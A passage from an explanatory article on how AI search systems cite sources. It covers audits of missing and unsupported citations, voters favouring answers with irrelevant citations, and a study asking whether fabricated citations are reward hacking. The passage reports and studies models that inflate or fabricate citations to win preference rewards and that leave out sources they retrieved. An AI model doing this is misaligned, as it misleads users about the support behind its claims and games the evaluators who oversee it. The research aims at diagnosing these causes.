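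In the health audit, Overviews cited nothing for 6.4 per cent of low-risk questions and 17.6 per cent of high-risk ones, such as possible emergencies. Questions that produced Overviews without citations averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for the rest. The model may drop citations when support is doubtful, but the pattern could also arise because the search engine finds nothing useful for such long questions. Among questions of 44 words or fewer, Overviews without citations were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

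This audit also gives some evidence about coverage, because each question came with a list of points that physicians expected in a good answer. The Overviews earned only 21.6 per cent of the points for completeness. Omission was a serious problem, but it had no visible connection with citing. Overviews without citations scored 40.4 per cent on accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39.2 per cent. Some of the missing content reflects a limit on length, because the lists were written for longer answers than Google gives.

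Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found stronger evidence that systems leave out sources they could have cited. They analysed conversations and search logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to current models through the companies' APIs. Between 30 and 46 per cent of claims were supported by the citation next to them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14 to 53 per cent were supported only by a page that the system had retrieved but not cited.

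In those cases the system had a sound source but didn't cite it. A precision reward could teach a model to do this. But the model may also have learned the fact in its original training, and the retrieved page may happen to agree.

In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, the model with the fewest real citations was again the least accurate. GLM-5.1 gave 97 citations to publications or trials that exist, and 4.1 per cent of them fully supported the claim. DeepSeek-V4 gave 3,342, and 41.2 per cent of them did. The comparison leaves out fabricated citations, which GLM-5.1 also produced, so its low count may not reflect a tendency to cite sparingly.

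### Users prefer more citations

Training a model on users' preferences probably pushes it toward more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from LMArena, which Strauss and colleagues also used. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates from paired votes how each feature of an answer affects its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means answers with more of the feature tend to win.

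The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones, presumably because few voters opened the links.

This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't vary the citations while keeping the rest of the answer the same. Answer length had a larger coefficient (0.334), and longer answers have room for more citations. Models that reason before answering also won more often while citing fewer sources than comparable models. Still, training a reward model on these votes would do little to teach it to distinguish good citations from useless ones.

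In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether an evaluator who never checks sources would favour models that have been through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Naboulsi, who works at the consultancy Sparq, registered the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model. A simple preference model was trained on 14,400 answers by Tülu 3 models, half of them post-trained. It used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, and not whether the cited works exist.

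Naboulsi then gave the preference model 3,600 pairs of answers from a different family, OLMo 2, each pairing an answer from the original model with one from its post-trained version. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 85.8 per cent of pairs. When the two answers could differ by at most one citation, the figure fell to 78.8 per cent. That control still allows pairs with one citation against none, which Naboulsi points out was the most common contrast in the data. Naboulsi concludes that the number of citations accounted for the preference.

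A rough calculation supports this. The post-trained OLMo model gave at least one citation in 76.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 5.3 per cent for the original model. Picking whichever answer has a citation, and choosing at random when both or neither do, would select the post-trained answer in 85.5 per cent of pairs. The preference model's other information barely improved on that figure.

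The result shows that post-trained models cite more and that a careless evaluator could reward them for it, but not that any evaluator did. The models also wrote without a search tool, and many of their citations were fabricated, so the study is weak evidence about products that retrieve their sources.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward

Developers of commercial systems rarely publish the rewards they train with, so an auditor has to infer them from the systems' answers. But the same number of citations can have many causes.

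How much a system cites depends partly on whether it decides to search. In *Sources of Truth*, researchers sent 1,140 prompts to both consumer products and APIs. The products averaged 14.0 citations per answer and the APIs 9.4, while 7.3 per cent of the products' answers and 19.8 per cent of the APIs' had no citation. Most of the uncited API answers came from gpt-5.4-mini, which searched for only half of its prompts and never cited anything when it hadn't searched. Testing only the API would therefore have made the company's assistant appear to cite much less than it does for its users.

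How often a model searches also depends on its system prompt, the long set of instructions that a company gives it and that users don't normally see. Amani and colleagues took published reconstructions of these prompts for three OpenAI models and gave each model the others' instructions about when to search. o4-mini searched for 634 of 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. In the opposite swap, GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 to 169. The instructions had a clear effect, but most of the difference between the models remained.

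Naboulsi's experiment counted citations rather than searches. Twelve models gave an average of 0.87 citations per answer to a plain question. Asking for at least two sources raised this to 1.48. Telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation lowered it to 0.46, and the share of answers with any citation fell from 68 to 32 per cent. One line in a prompt can therefore make a model cite sparsely without any change to its training.

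Even when two models get the same prompt and documents, a difference in how much they cite could come from any stage of training. The smallest Tülu 3 model rose from 0.26 to 1.41 citations per answer during post-training, and more than half of that rise came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. If a company's example answers contain few citations, its model's answers probably will too.

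A precision reward can lead a system to cite less, but if the developer combines it with user preferences, the preferences may push the number of citations back up. An audit that finds many citations therefore doesn't prove that the reward was sound.

### What would separate the causes

The most useful thing a developer could publish is the reward, including its weights, the judge and the score for an uncited answer. The developer could also publish the system prompt and how citation precision, citations per answer and answer coverage changed during training. If precision rose while the other two fell, and the prompt and search tools stayed the same, the reward would be the most likely cause.

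Strauss and colleagues recommend a standard log that lists every page a system retrieves and every page it cites. With this log, an outsider could tell whether the search found nothing or the model ignored what it found, but not why the model ignored it.

A controlled experiment could identify the cause directly. Researchers would train copies of one open model from the same checkpoint, on the same questions and retrieved passages, with several random seeds per group. One group would get a reward for citation precision, another would get a reward that also counts required facts, and a third would get no citation reward. They would then test every copy under at least two prompts, one that asks for citations and one that doesn't mention them. If only the precision group began to cite less, and did so under both prompts, the precision reward would be responsible. Naboulsi likewise says that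 proving a reward causes fabricated citations would require changing the reward during training.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can rule out some other causes of a change in how much it cites. They could switch off its search tool, paste identical passages into the prompt, and compare successive versions through the API. Using passages that support some claims fully and others only partly would show whether newer versions drop the doubtful citations first. A change between versions would then point to training, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a reward, a new set of example answers or users' votes.
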